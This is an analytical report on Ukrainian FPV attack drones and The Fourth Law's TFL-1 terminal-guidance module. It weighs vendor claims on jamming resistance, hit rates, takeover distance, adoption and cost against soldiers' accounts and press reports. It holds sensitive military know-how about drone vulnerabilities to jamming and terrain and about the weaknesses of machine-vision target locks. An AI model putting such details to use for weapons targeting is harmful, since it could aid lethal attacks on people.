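# The Fourth Law's drone guidance modules in Ukraine: frontline use against Russian jamming

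## Why Russian jamming stops piloted drones

Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have increasingly fought with small, cheap drones that a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. These are called first-person-view (FPV) drones, and the attack version explodes on impact. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, puts 2025 production at close to three million in Ukraine and around two million in Russia. Such drones now inflict most of the casualties on both sides, according to The New York Times' *He Made a Gadget to Amuse Pets* (2026). But pilot and drone depend on a radio connection, which Russian forces attack with electronic warfare (EW), the military use of radio signals. They chiefly use jamming, which drowns out the signals between drone and pilot.

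The Kyiv company The Fourth Law sells a module, TFL-1, that addresses this by steering the drone through the last few hundred metres to a target the pilot has already chosen. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, ran Petcube, which makes a device for watching and entertaining pets by smartphone, until the day Russia began its full-scale invasion. He started The Fourth Law in late 2023 (Stanislavova, 2026, *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*). Around the same time, the Petcube team switched to battlefield cameras and became Odd Systems. The two were sister companies until 1 December 2026, when Azhnyuk announced their merger. The merged firm will drop the Odd Systems brand, operate as The Fourth Law and keep making Odd Systems' thermal and daytime cameras. The companies have not disclosed the terms. Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally*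 (2026) reports that more than 200 drone manufacturers use the two firms' technology. That figure covers cameras as well as guidance, so it is a poor measure of how many drones carry the module.

### One attack, from launch to impact

Jakub Jajcay's (2025) account of his team's attacks, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, shows what the radio connection has to do during a flight. Jajcay is a former Slovak officer who volunteered on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025, and he does not sell drones or modules.

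When higher command requested an attack, the team prepared a drone and, about a quarter of the time, found a fault that grounded it. The fault was most often in the receiver for the pilot's commands or the transmitter for the video. These two signals make up the control link. The team also needed a free frequency. On a busy stretch of the front, as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, and the wait could last half an hour.

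The pilot wore goggles that showed the view from the drone's camera, and might be ten kilometres away from the drone. To keep the price down, the drones carried no compass, satellite receiver or other navigation aid. The pilot found the way from landmarks in the video and spoken directions from a navigator, who could usually see the same video along with footage from reconnaissance drones. If the video cut out on the way out, the pilot could no longer see where the drone was going or tell where it was. The pilot also couldn't hold the drone in place until the video returned, because an FPV drone cannot really hover or fly slowly.

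The pilot has to make the finest corrections in the last seconds of the final dive, when the link is weakest. The target may be moving or no bigger than a doorway. When everything went well, the drone struck about 15 minutes after the request.

### Two ways to lose the link

One cause is enemy jamming. A radio signal weakens with distance, so as a drone flies away from its pilot and towards a jammer, the pilot's commands grow fainter and the jamming grows stronger. Armies put jammers where drones are likely to arrive. Jajcay saw this on his own side, where infantry and vehicle crews often had small portable jammers and switched them on when they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. He writes only one thing about Russian jamming, which is that his commanders sometimes ordered flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly running in the target area. He found that FPV flights were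 effectively impossible while jammers were on.

In an investigation for The New York Times, C.J. Chivers describes Ukrainian attempts to hit some empty warehouses on the edge of the village of Borysivka. Footage from a reconnaissance drone had suggested that Russian drone operators were using them. A Ukrainian pilot tried twice with ordinary piloted drones, but Russian jammers stopped them. For the third attempt, the Ukrainians used the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

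Terrain can also cut the control link, which needs a more or less clear line between pilot and drone. The radio horizon is the limit beyond which terrain or the Earth's curve blocks that line. A drone flying high has a clear line over trees and rooftops, but as it dives, the horizon closes in, and a hill or a building can cut the link even with no jammer nearby. Jajcay mentions targets that drones could not attack because they lay behind a hill. For other targets, pilots aimed the drone from above and hoped that inertia would carry it there after the signal dropped, which was too imprecise for a target as small as a window.

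Journalists sometimes treat jamming and flying out of radio range as one cause. The New York Times wrote in April 2026 that about 90% of drones crash rather than hit a target, because jammers block the video or the drones fly out of radio range. DroneXL, a drone news site, summarized the article that day by saying that Russian jamming causes roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones to crash, a much stronger claim than the Times made.

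Destroying a jammer doesn't help when a hill blocks the signal. A module that takes over the steering near the target should in principle help with both problems, provided the drone gets close enough for the pilot to choose a target before the link is lost.

### How often piloted drones fail

The Times gave no source for its 90% figure. Azhnyuk had given an equivalent figure in 2025, when he told the news site WhoWhatWhy that only about 10% of piloted attack drones hit their targets, which the site attributed largely to human error and jamming. Since the Times article is a profile of Azhnyuk, its number may well come from him too. He has an interest in a low hit rate for piloted drones because it makes his module look better. DroneXL also reports a baseline hit rate of 20%, from preliminary brigade data on TFL-1, and concedes that both figures rest on limited battlefield samples.

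Jajcay kept his own statistics, and they look quite different.

| What happened to the drone | Share of sorties flown |
|---|---|
| It hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| It hit the target but the charge failed | about 10% |
| Enemy jamming downed it | 31% |
| Ukrainian jamming downed it, without advance warning to the team | about 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3% |
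| Everything else | about 10% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows, assuming they don't overlap. It covers missed dives, collisions with trees and power lines, batteries that died in flight, and links that broke behind terrain. By these figures, the team lost about three times as many drones to enemy jamming as to all of those causes combined. Terrain probably hindered the team more than the table suggests, because a team doesn't launch at a target it knows it can't reach.

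Jajcay's 43% hit rate is the share of flown drones that struck their intended target. When he adds the missions his team declined beforehand because of weather, technical problems or electronic interference, the success rate drops to between 20% and 30%. That implies roughly 45 to 115 declined missions for every 100 flown, an unknown share of them due to jamming. On the other hand, the 31% would have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying into active jamming.

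Even Jajcay's lowest figure is double Azhnyuk's 10%, although Jajcay advises NATO armies against buying the weapon. This may be partly because most of his team's flights were second strikes on something that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit, and a damaged vehicle is presumably easier to hit than one driving at speed. Only a single-digit percentage of missions delivered a precision strike that no other weapon could have managed. His numbers also come from one team in one sector, and he does not publish the raw counts. They are still more credible than a round number from a seller, because he says what he counted. Piloted drones probably missed more often than they hit in 2024 and 2025, and 10% looks like the pessimistic end of the range.

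It is less clear whether jamming is still as heavy. In LB.ua's *Вічні перегони. Як розвивається український РЕБ під час війни* (2026), published in July, Ukrainian electronic warfare specialists say that Russian electronic warfare is weaker than it used to be, especially against Starlink, the satellite internet service. But they work for one side in the war and may not be impartial, and Starlink is a different target from the ordinary radio of an FPV drone. Their remark suggests that Jajcay's 31% may be out of date, but it doesn't include a newer figure.

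### Replacing the radio with a cable

The other main way to counter jamming is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable, which the drone unreels from a spool as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so jamming cannot affect them. A hill between pilot and drone also matters much less, because the signal no longer needs a clear line through the air. Russia began to deploy fibre-optic drones in 2023, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026), and Ukraine adopted them after heavy vehicle losses.

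A fibre-optic drone has to lift its whole spool of cable at take-off, so extra range means extra weight. The longest known cables run to about 50 kilometres, and Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* describes fibre-optic drones destroying tanks as far as 40 kilometres from the operator. Jajcay, who had no personal experience with these drones, learned from others that the cable snags on obstacles and that the drone cannot circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. Several operators told him they resisted using these drones. In mid-2025 he estimated that a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

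That was before the fibre shortage. Standard Chinese fibre cost $2.33 a kilometre in January 2025 and $5.83 a year later, according to Kyiv Post, and the price then rose much faster. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports a rise from $4–5 to $20 and sometimes $30, which left drone makers on both sides filling old contracts at a loss. Nikolaev (2026), in *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*, gives nearly the same figures in November, from about $4 in the spring to $30. He writes for Vesti, a Russian state outlet that has reason to emphasise Ukrainian difficulties, but he is relaying the Financial Times, and Militarnyi, a Ukrainian outlet, reports a similar rise. At $30 a kilometre, the fibre for a ten-kilometre flight costs $300, up from $40. By comparison, Jajcay put the materiel for an entire radio-controlled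 sortie at about $500.

Long cables have risen most in price. The Ukrainian soldier Dimko Zhluktenko, quoted by 404 Media, wrote in May 2026 that a 50-kilometre spool had gone from $300 to "easily $2500", and that units were using fibre less than before.

AI data centres and the Russian and Ukrainian armies all need enormous amounts of optical fibre and are competing for it. 404 Media estimates that Russia and Ukraine together use 50 to 60 million kilometres a year. According to Nikolaev, the Financial Times estimates that demand from drone makers could reach 146 million kilometres by the end of 2026, 155% more than a year earlier. That implies about 57 million kilometres for the year before, which roughly matches 404 Media's figure. Ukraine makes no optical fibre, and Russia's only factory, in Saransk, has been out of action since Ukrainian drones destroyed it in spring 2025, so both countries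 buy from China.

Ukraine is in a weaker position than Russia to buy fibre-optic cable. Hundreds of Ukrainian companies and middlemen order separately, while Russia has secured 37 million miles (about 60 million kilometres) of cable, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. New supply will be slow to arrive because, according to the American Ceramic Society, plants for the glass blanks from which manufacturers draw fibre typically take 18 to 24 months to build.

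Ukrainian deliveries of fibre-optic drones nevertheless held up through the spring. According to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), Ukraine received 374,000 of these drones through central contracts in 2025 and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. The ministry had begun to let contract prices follow the price of fibre, and it was reporting on the success of its own reform. Units also get drones outside those contracts, but 374,000 is only about an eighth of the FPV drones Ukraine produced in 2025, which suggests that most FPV drones still flew by radio.

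Azhnyuk uses the shortage to promote autonomous drones. In an April 2026 statement quoted in Smith (2026), *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, he called autonomous FPV drones "a real alternative to fiber-optic drones", more cost-effective and longer-range. Roy Gardiner, an analyst at Defense Tech for Ukraine, told 404 Media that he expects work on partial autonomy to speed up as fibre-optic drones become scarcer. He also pointed to a competing option, the Starlink antennas Ukraine has been putting on attack drones. He said Russia cannot practically jam them, and that an antenna now costs less than the longest spools of cable.

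## How the module takes over when the link fails

Fibre-optic cable and Starlink protect the connection between pilot and drone. TFL-1 instead lets the drone finish the attack after the connection is lost, provided the pilot has already chosen a target. Reporters from WhoWhatWhy in 2025 and NPR in October 2026 watched The Fourth Law demonstrate this near Kyiv. In both cases, company staff were testing the module against a car, not using it in combat.

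### Two tests against a car

In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a pilot with the call sign Professor starts by flying the drone himself, with a control stick and live video. The drone carries no explosive, and its target is a run-down car that another employee is driving along a dirt road. Professor selects the car and watches the monitor until a red flash shows that the drone's onboard computer has locked on and started to follow the car in the camera image. He then lets go of the stick, and the drone flies itself to the car while the computer keeps correcting its course.

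The car in WhoWhatWhy's account was an old Lada with protective metal nets, driving up and down a test road. An employee told the operator to try a steep dive from 200 metres. When the operator locked on, a green marker in the centre of the screen turned red, and the drone adjusted its path and dived on its own. Just before impact, the operator took back control and called off the attack to keep the Lada intact, and the team repeated the exercise from other angles.

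That last-second rescue was possible only because the control link still worked, and NPR doesn't describe any jamming. The test therefore showed that the drone could steer itself at a moving car, but not that it could do so under jamming. Once jamming has cut off the pilot's commands in combat, nobody can call the drone back.

Some evidence from the front suggests that a drone can stay locked on its target after losing its link, though none of it comes from drones known to carry TFL-1. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian attack drone, which kept its lock and flew on after losing its signal. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres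 away and said he could not have hit it without the extra guidance. His brigade, the 58th, flies drones with TFL-1, but the Reuters report doesn't name the system he used.

The soldier Dmytro Zhluktenko says many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (Babych, 2026) relays his explanation from Business Insider. One of his examples is the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through Starlink. If its signal drops out during a sharp turn or a steep dive, the lock lets it finish the attack. Terminal guidance, the automatic steering in the last part of the flight, can therefore be useful even on a drone whose link is hard to jam.

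### Following a vehicle instead of a patch of pixels

Many Ukrainian drones have had some form of target lock for a while. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates the growing Russian and Ukrainian interest in drones with machine vision to mid-2023 at the latest. In the simpler systems, the pilot marks something on the screen, and the software searches each new frame for the same small patch of the picture. These systems work rather like a camera's autofocus, a comparison that the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* uses to argue that the technology is not revolutionary.

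The patch of the image that the pilot marked keeps changing. The target looks larger as the drone approaches, and a vehicle that drives into shadow or behind a line of trees may no longer resemble the original patch. The software can then lose the vehicle or drift onto something beside it.

Azhnyuk says that TFL-1 deals with this by recognising the vehicle as a whole. In Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, he explains that the module follows the vehicle's boundaries and steers for the middle, while other systems "grab a group of pixels" that may not stay near the centre of the target. The module uses a neural network, which is software that learns from examples. The head of the company's test team told NPR that the examples come from hours of combat footage and include cars, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. A tank looks darker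 in shadow but keeps the same outline, so software that has learned what tanks look like has a better chance of tracking it.

Mex similarly says that his system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that it corrects the mark if he places it a little off the target. Reuters quotes him as saying that the mark can be two to three kilometres off, but he probably meant metres, since kilometres would be far beyond anything the makers promise.

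The module may not recognise every target equally well. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises a November 2025 Le Monde report, lists three modes: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting, and blue, with an enhanced neural network, for armoured vehicles. An engineer whom Velhan calls Tony says that reliable performance is "extremely difficult", especially when the software must recognise soldiers on foot without advanced optics. The company's explanation of boundaries and middles also concerns vehicles, as did both tests that journalists saw.

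### Cruise mode

TFL-1 has a second function, for jamming on the way to the target. When jamming cuts off the pilot, the drone can switch to cruise mode and continue along its trajectory until the pilot regains control, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian weapons. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* says that this helps pilots get through "curtain" interference, presumably a belt of jamming that the drone can cross.

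This would be a real improvement on the drones that Jajcay flew, which could neither hover nor find their own way when the video disappeared. But cruise mode only holds a course and doesn't look for a target. When the picture comes back, the pilot still has to work out where the drone is, and if the jamming continues all the way to the target, the picture doesn't come back. The company named cruise mode when it launched the module in July 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*), but the published accounts don't include a figure for how many drones it has brought through jamming.

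### How close the drone has to get

The distance at which the module can take over has grown, at least on paper:

| Date | Stated distance | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 500 metres | The company's launch announcement, via Hubina |
| November 2025 | 400 to 500 metres | Le Monde, via Velhan |
| 2026 | 500 to 1,000 metres without communication, for the Lupynis-10 | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
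| July 2026 | Up to 1,000 metres, for the Kolibri 10 Advance | DroneXL |
| October 2026 | 500 metres, for the Lupynis-10 | NPR |

The Lupynis-10 is The Fourth Law's own drone, and the Kolibri 10 Advance, made by the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, carries the same module. NPR still gave 500 metres in October 2026, so 1,000 metres is probably a maximum for good conditions. The only outside support for any of these distances comes from a soldier in Velhan's summary, who says the module could track a moving target from 400 metres in his unit's trials.

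Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the Lupynis-10 a top speed of 80 km/h, at which the drone would cover 500 metres in a little over 20 seconds and 1,000 metres in 45. The module replaces the pilot for less than a minute of a flight that may last many times that. But the company says pilots often lose contact in this stretch, according to Litnarovych's report for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*.

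### Which drones the module can save

Jamming and the radio horizon are most likely to break the link during the final dive. The module helps because the drone no longer needs the link once it has locked onto the target.

Before the lock, though, the drone is an ordinary piloted one. Maksym Teftul, who is responsible for electronic warfare products at TAF Industries, explains in RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ та "автопілот"* (2026) that jamming either the commands or the video is enough to neutralise the drone. The pilot needs the video to choose a target and the commands to fly towards it and lock on. Jammers that work farther from the target can therefore end the attack before the pilot can lock on.

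The makers claim only that the drones can finish an attack if the link fails in its last stage. Ukrainian Armor, which builds another drone with TFL-1, advertises a precise strike despite a complete loss of communication "at the final stage of the attack", according to *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) similarly reports that the Kolibri can finish its attack if the link breaks on the final leg, after the drone has locked onto its target.

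A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, and every drone that keeps its link to the end hits the target. The module rescues three out of four drones that lose their link after the pilot can lock on. In one case the jamming is mostly near the target, and in the other it reaches farther out.

| Invented example, per 100 launches | Jamming near the target | Jamming farther out |
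|---|---|---|
| Lost before the pilot can lock on | 40 | 70 |
| Close enough for a lock | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, link fails afterwards | 40 | 20 |
| Hits without the module | 20 | 10 |
| Extra hits with the module | 30 | 15 |
| Total hits with the module | 50 | 25 |

The module multiplies the number of hits by two and a half in both cases. But with the jamming farther out, three quarters of the drones still fail, and even a perfect module could not get more than 30 hits. About 83% of locks end in a hit in both cases, so a seller who counted only the drones that locked on would report the same success rate, even though the unit got half as many hits with the jamming farther out.

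If cruise mode carried 12 of the 70 drones through the jamming to where the pilot could see again, and they then did as well as the others, the total would rise from 25 hits to 35. A longer takeover distance would also help, because the module could then rescue some of the drones that fail before the lock. The real proportions are unknown, and Jajcay's figures for his own team don't separate drones lost on the way from drones lost in the final dive.

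### Doubts about cameras and software

A longer takeover distance requires more from the camera, because a vehicle twice as far away appears half as wide and half as tall, and so covers only a quarter as many pixels. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" says that detection quickly becomes less reliable when a target is only a few pixels in size. Good sensors would help, but they are expensive, especially thermal ones, and are destroyed with the drone.

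Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told the Kyiv Independent that the enormous amount of drone footage Ukraine has collected since 2022 comes from "mostly analog, cheap cameras". She thinks software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. With TFL-1, the pilot makes those distinctions before locking onto the target. But the pilot also sees through a cheap camera, and can't correct a mistake after the link is lost.

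The Fourth Law is addressing the camera problem with both better software and better cameras. It now sells a night version of the Lupynis-10, with a thermal camera, for 48,000 hryvnias, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. The ordinary drone costs 20,500 hryvnias, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, so a unit could buy two for less than one night version. The merger with Odd Systems may eventually bring the cost down. The two companies want to scale up production of cameras and autonomy systems together, with a thermal imaging release planned for 2027, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026).

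Weather can also disrupt any drone that steers by camera. The Kyiv Independent also describes a test of a different Ukrainian system in which light rain blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and reached the target. A small attack drone in its final dive has only seconds to recover. Higher speeds also make drones harder to control, Azhnyuk told Defence Express, in remarks quoted by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. He said that detecting and tracking a target are not the hardest parts, but he was talking about interceptors that chase other drones, a much harder task than hitting a car. DroneXL reports that the Kolibri can lock onto a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, but points out that the manufacturers' performance claims are not independent test data.

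The enemy can also try to fool the software by changing how a target looks, or shoot the drone down, since terminal guidance does not protect it from gunfire. Denys, an engineer at The Fourth Law, told WhoWhatWhy that the system can already tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart, and that soldiers would notice the drone too late to shoot it or outrun it. He offered no test results for either claim.

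An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press anonymously that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see, including Russian tanks in fields, even though their software had been trained on such footage. "Our training models are not good right now," he said, though he expected them to improve. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems develops this kind of software, replied that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and that the next version will match the best pilots. Hipp is selling the product, and his figure measures the model's certainty about an image rather than its success rate in battle.

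But the officer was describing drones that have to find a target, while TFL-1 follows one that a pilot has already found. Following is easier because the software already has the target's rough position in the picture and its appearance from a moment before. The two tasks overlap, since The Fourth Law's advantage over simpler locks depends on recognising vehicles, and a module that fails to recognise a half-hidden tank may lose it in the last few hundred metres. His criticism applies much more directly to the drones the company wants to build next, which would search for targets themselves.

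## Which units use the module and how many have been supplied

The earliest named user of TFL-1 is the 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade. In the company's launch announcement, relayed by Hubina, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, said his pilots had flown drones with the module since March 2025. The reported number of users has grown since then. Most of the counts come from The Fourth Law, which tends to release them with other good news. The July 2025 launch announcement also covered the company's first funding round. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* reported the February 2026 count along with an investment from Axon, the American maker of TASER stun guns, and the December 2026 count came with the merger.

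| Date | Reported use | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The 58th Brigade starts flying drones with the module | The brigade's commander, in a company announcement |
| July 2025 | "Dozens of units"; "thousands" of modules at the front | The company; Azhnyuk |
| November 2025 | About 20 brigades | Le Monde, via Velhan |
| Around the end of 2025 | More than 30 "military formations" | Ukraine's Arms Monitor, which was in correspondence with the company |
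| February 2026 | More than 50 units | The company, via Tech.eu |
| December 2026 | More than 70 units | The company, via Militarnyi |

The counts don't all measure the same thing, so the rise from 20 to 70 may not reflect steady growth. A brigade has thousands of soldiers and may include several units that fly drones, while a "unit" can be almost any size. Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* (2026) uses the Ukrainian word *pidrozdil* for the December figure, which can mean a battalion, a company or something smaller. Seventy of these could belong to far fewer than 70 brigades. "Formation" normally means a brigade or larger, though the newsletter doesn't define it. The difference in measures may explain why the company already had "dozens of units" in July 2025, according to dev.ua's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk's startup The Fourth Law announced the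 first round of funding*, while Le Monde found only about 20 brigades four months later.

The counts also cover different products. The February figure is for the TFL-1 module and the Lupynis-10 drone. In December, Militarnyi and Stanislavova reported 70 units using any of the company's guidance systems, which by then included a module for dropping bombs and another that helps interceptor drones spot Russian Shahed attack drones. Компьютерное Обозрение counts users of any product from either company, which would include cameras. Some of the 20 or so units added since February may therefore never have flown a drone with TFL-1.

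The counts also don't show how heavily each unit relies on the module, because a unit that tried ten modules is counted the same as one that fits them to every drone. Shevchuk said the module's advantages were clearest on "special missions", which suggests that his brigade didn't use it for every attack.

### How modules reach the front

Some units buy modules directly. Velhan reports that the 412th Nemesis Brigade, which operates between Zaporizhzhia and Pokrovske, bought 100. At the prices Velhan gives, that order cost $5,000 to $10,000, about as much as 10 to 20 complete Lupynis-10 drones. Another frontline unit was sceptical at first but ordered a batch after a demonstration, and then 30 more. These small orders are more like extended trials than a decision to re-equip a brigade.

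The armed forces can also buy the company's Lupynis-10, either singly or as a set of 100 drones with a ground control station.

Other manufacturers can build the module into their drones, either by buying the hardware or by licensing the software. This is probably the quickest way to equip large numbers of drones, because these manufacturers already have factories and customers. The company said in July 2025 that more than a dozen major FPV makers had integrated TFL-1, and by February 2026 it claimed that dozens had.

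In September 2025, Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest drone manufacturers, announced mass production of a version of its Vyriy-10 drone with the module. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* calls the Vyriy-10 one of the most widely used FPV drones at the front, so this could supply far more modules than a few direct sales. But Vyriy didn't say in the announcement how many it would build.

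Ukrainian Armor followed in April 2026 with the UB60D, a smaller drone. TAF Industries and The Fourth Law began working together that spring, and in July they announced approval of the Kolibri 10 Advance.

Units can order such drones through two state-backed online marketplaces, DOT-Chain Defence and Brave1 Market. On DOT-Chain Defence, combat units spend budget money on equipment they choose, in addition to what the state buys centrally. On Brave1 Market, they can also spend "e-points", which the government awards for destroying Russian equipment or killing or wounding Russian soldiers. An e-point buys about 10,000 hryvnias' worth of equipment, according to Scroll.media, and a unit earns an extra one for each confirmed target it destroys with a drone that has the guidance system. The Vyriy-10 with TFL-1 cost 18,500 hryvnias, so one bonus point covered more than half the price of another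 drone. Some of the demand may therefore come from the bonus rather than from how well the module works.

### What codification establishes

The defence ministry normally has to codify a drone, or formally approve it for supply, before the state can buy it for its forces. According to 24 Канал, codification allows the defence forces to use a product and buy it with public money.

Scroll.media writes that NATO has codified TFL-1, and razomua.media refers to "NATO codification". This refers to NATO's system for cataloguing military equipment, which Ukraine also uses. Codification doesn't mean that NATO has tested or endorsed the module.

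Approval is some evidence that a drone works. Azhnyuk told razomua.media that codifying the company's autonomous drone took much longer than codifying an ordinary FPV drone because the rules are much stricter. Ukrainian Armor says tests confirmed the UB60D's effectiveness under difficult electronic warfare. But its announcement, relayed in *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, doesn't give the number of drones flown, the strength of the jamming or the number of hits. 24 Канал points out that the Kolibri's performance figures also lack details of the test method.

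Codification also doesn't show that anyone has bought the drone. When Ukrainian Armor announced the UB60D's approval, the drone was not yet listed on DOT-Chain or Brave1 Market. The Kolibri was already listed on both when its approval was reported, which is better evidence that units could get it but doesn't show how many were sold.

Different drones that carry the same module can each go through approval, so news of another approval does not necessarily mean that the guidance has advanced. The company said in July 2025 that its products had already passed codification. A year later, razomua.media reported the codification of the TFL-1 module along with the night version of the Lupynis-10. 24 Канал then called the Kolibri the company's second codified product with TFL-1, a count that leaves out the UB60D.

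### Capacity, deliveries and combat use

The largest reported figure is hundreds of thousands of modules a month. Hubina and dev.ua report from the July 2025 announcement that the company designed the module for that volume. Litnarovych changed this to a claim that the company could already produce that many.

That is very unlikely. Ukraine's entire FPV production in 2025 averaged about 250,000 drones a month, so the company would have been making enough modules for most of the country's new FPV drones. It had only just announced the start of mass production (Anisimova, 2025, *Ukrainian company TFL launches mass production of FPV drone targeting system TFL-1*). Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that same month that "thousands" of modules were at the front.

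The company has been much vaguer about actual deliveries. In IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (March 2026), it still said only "thousands". That could mean 3,000 or 90,000, so deliveries may have grown a great deal since the previous summer without changing the answer. But even 100,000 modules would have equipped only about one in thirty of the FPV drones Ukraine made in 2025.

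Militarnyi reported a larger figure at the time of the merger, saying that hundreds of thousands of combat drones carry cameras or autonomy modules from the two companies. According to Stanislavova, Azhnyuk says Odd Systems has made hundreds of thousands of thermal cameras, so cameras alone could account for all of these drones. The company gave no separate total for TFL-1.

In December 2026 both companies also said that demand for their cameras and guidance systems exceeded what they could produce, and gave this as the main reason for merging. This makes it less likely that the company was making hundreds of thousands of modules a month, although sellers often say demand exceeds supply, and the shortage might be mainly in cameras. Iryna Suprunyuk, the company's communications director, told Militarnyi that dependence on Chinese components was "critical", and the companies plan to reduce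 it, starting with thermal sensors.

As of early December 2026, neither the Ukrainian government nor The Fourth Law appears to have announced a large state order for the module or a delivery total. Such an order would be the best evidence that the module had moved beyond trials and purchases by individual units. Velhan's summary of Le Monde says that the company expected the government to buy more. The Ministry of Defence's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026) gives the nearest official figure: the military received 485,000 drones and other items worth 31.4 billion hryvnias through DOT-Chain in 2026. Units can choose from nearly 800 products from more than 200 manufacturers on this marketplace, so the total doesn't show how many of the drones had TFL-1.

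Fewer modules have been used in combat than have been delivered. A delivered module may still be in storage, or on a drone that never takes off or crashes before the pilot can lock onto a target. Velhan's summary includes 10 launches in one unit's trial and the first 20 strikes by Nemesis. Those 30 flights are far too few to show how widely units use the module, though the company presumably has much better records.

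### What the module costs

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent in July 2025 that the module added roughly $70 to the cost of a drone. In November, Velhan gave a range of $50 to $100, so the price seems to have been fairly stable in 2025. There is no sign of a large change in the 2026 reports, though they mostly give a percentage instead of a price.

The company said in July 2025 that its products raised the cost of an FPV drone by 10% to 20%. By September Azhnyuk was putting the increase at about 10%, and the company has repeated that figure since, including in December 2026.

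The older range fits the published prices better. Ukraine's Arms Monitor converts the Lupynis-10's price of 20,500 hryvnias to $480. If $70 of that is for the module, the rest of the drone costs $410 and the module adds about 17%:

| Price of the module | Cost of a $480 drone without it | Increase due to the module |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $430 | 12% |
| $70 | $410 | 17% |
| $100 | $380 | 26% |

At the same exchange rate, the Vyriy-10 with TFL-1 costs about $433, and a $70 module would add 19%. The company's 10% figure could still be right for more expensive drones, or for manufacturers that pay less than $50 because they buy in bulk or license only the software. Vyriy's chief executive, Oleksii Babenko, told Scroll.media that limiting the module's effect on the price was a key objective, and he called the result competitive even with an ordinary FPV drone.

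Price is therefore unlikely to be the reason most drones lacked the module. Adding a $70 module to all three million FPV drones Ukraine made in 2025 would have cost about $210 million. This is less than a third of the value of the equipment units received through DOT-Chain in 2026, which was 31.4 billion hryvnias, or roughly $735 million at the same rate.

### The forecast that most drones would have such systems

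When Vyriy announced its new drone in September 2025, Azhnyuk predicted that most frontline drones would have "autonomy systems like this" within six to nine months, or between March and June 2026. His prediction included competitors' systems as well as TFL-1.

The forecast was ambitious, since half of Ukraine's 2025 production of FPV drones was about 125,000 a month. In March 2026, at the start of Azhnyuk's forecast window, his company would confirm only that it had supplied "thousands" of modules in total. Other suppliers would have had to equip nearly all of the drones needed to meet the forecast. The company's plans also suggest that its modules were not yet in wide use. Around the turn of the year, it told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that in 2026 it would focus on scaling up and on "wider deployment in standard combat scenarios".

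By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. Azhnyuk had said in April that the fibre shortage was pushing more and more manufacturers and military units towards autonomous drones. Manufacturers could also put a target lock on fibre-optic drones, but they have much less reason to. The National Guard is a large force but only one of Ukraine's, and its choices may not be typical, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that most drones at the front steer themselves to the target.

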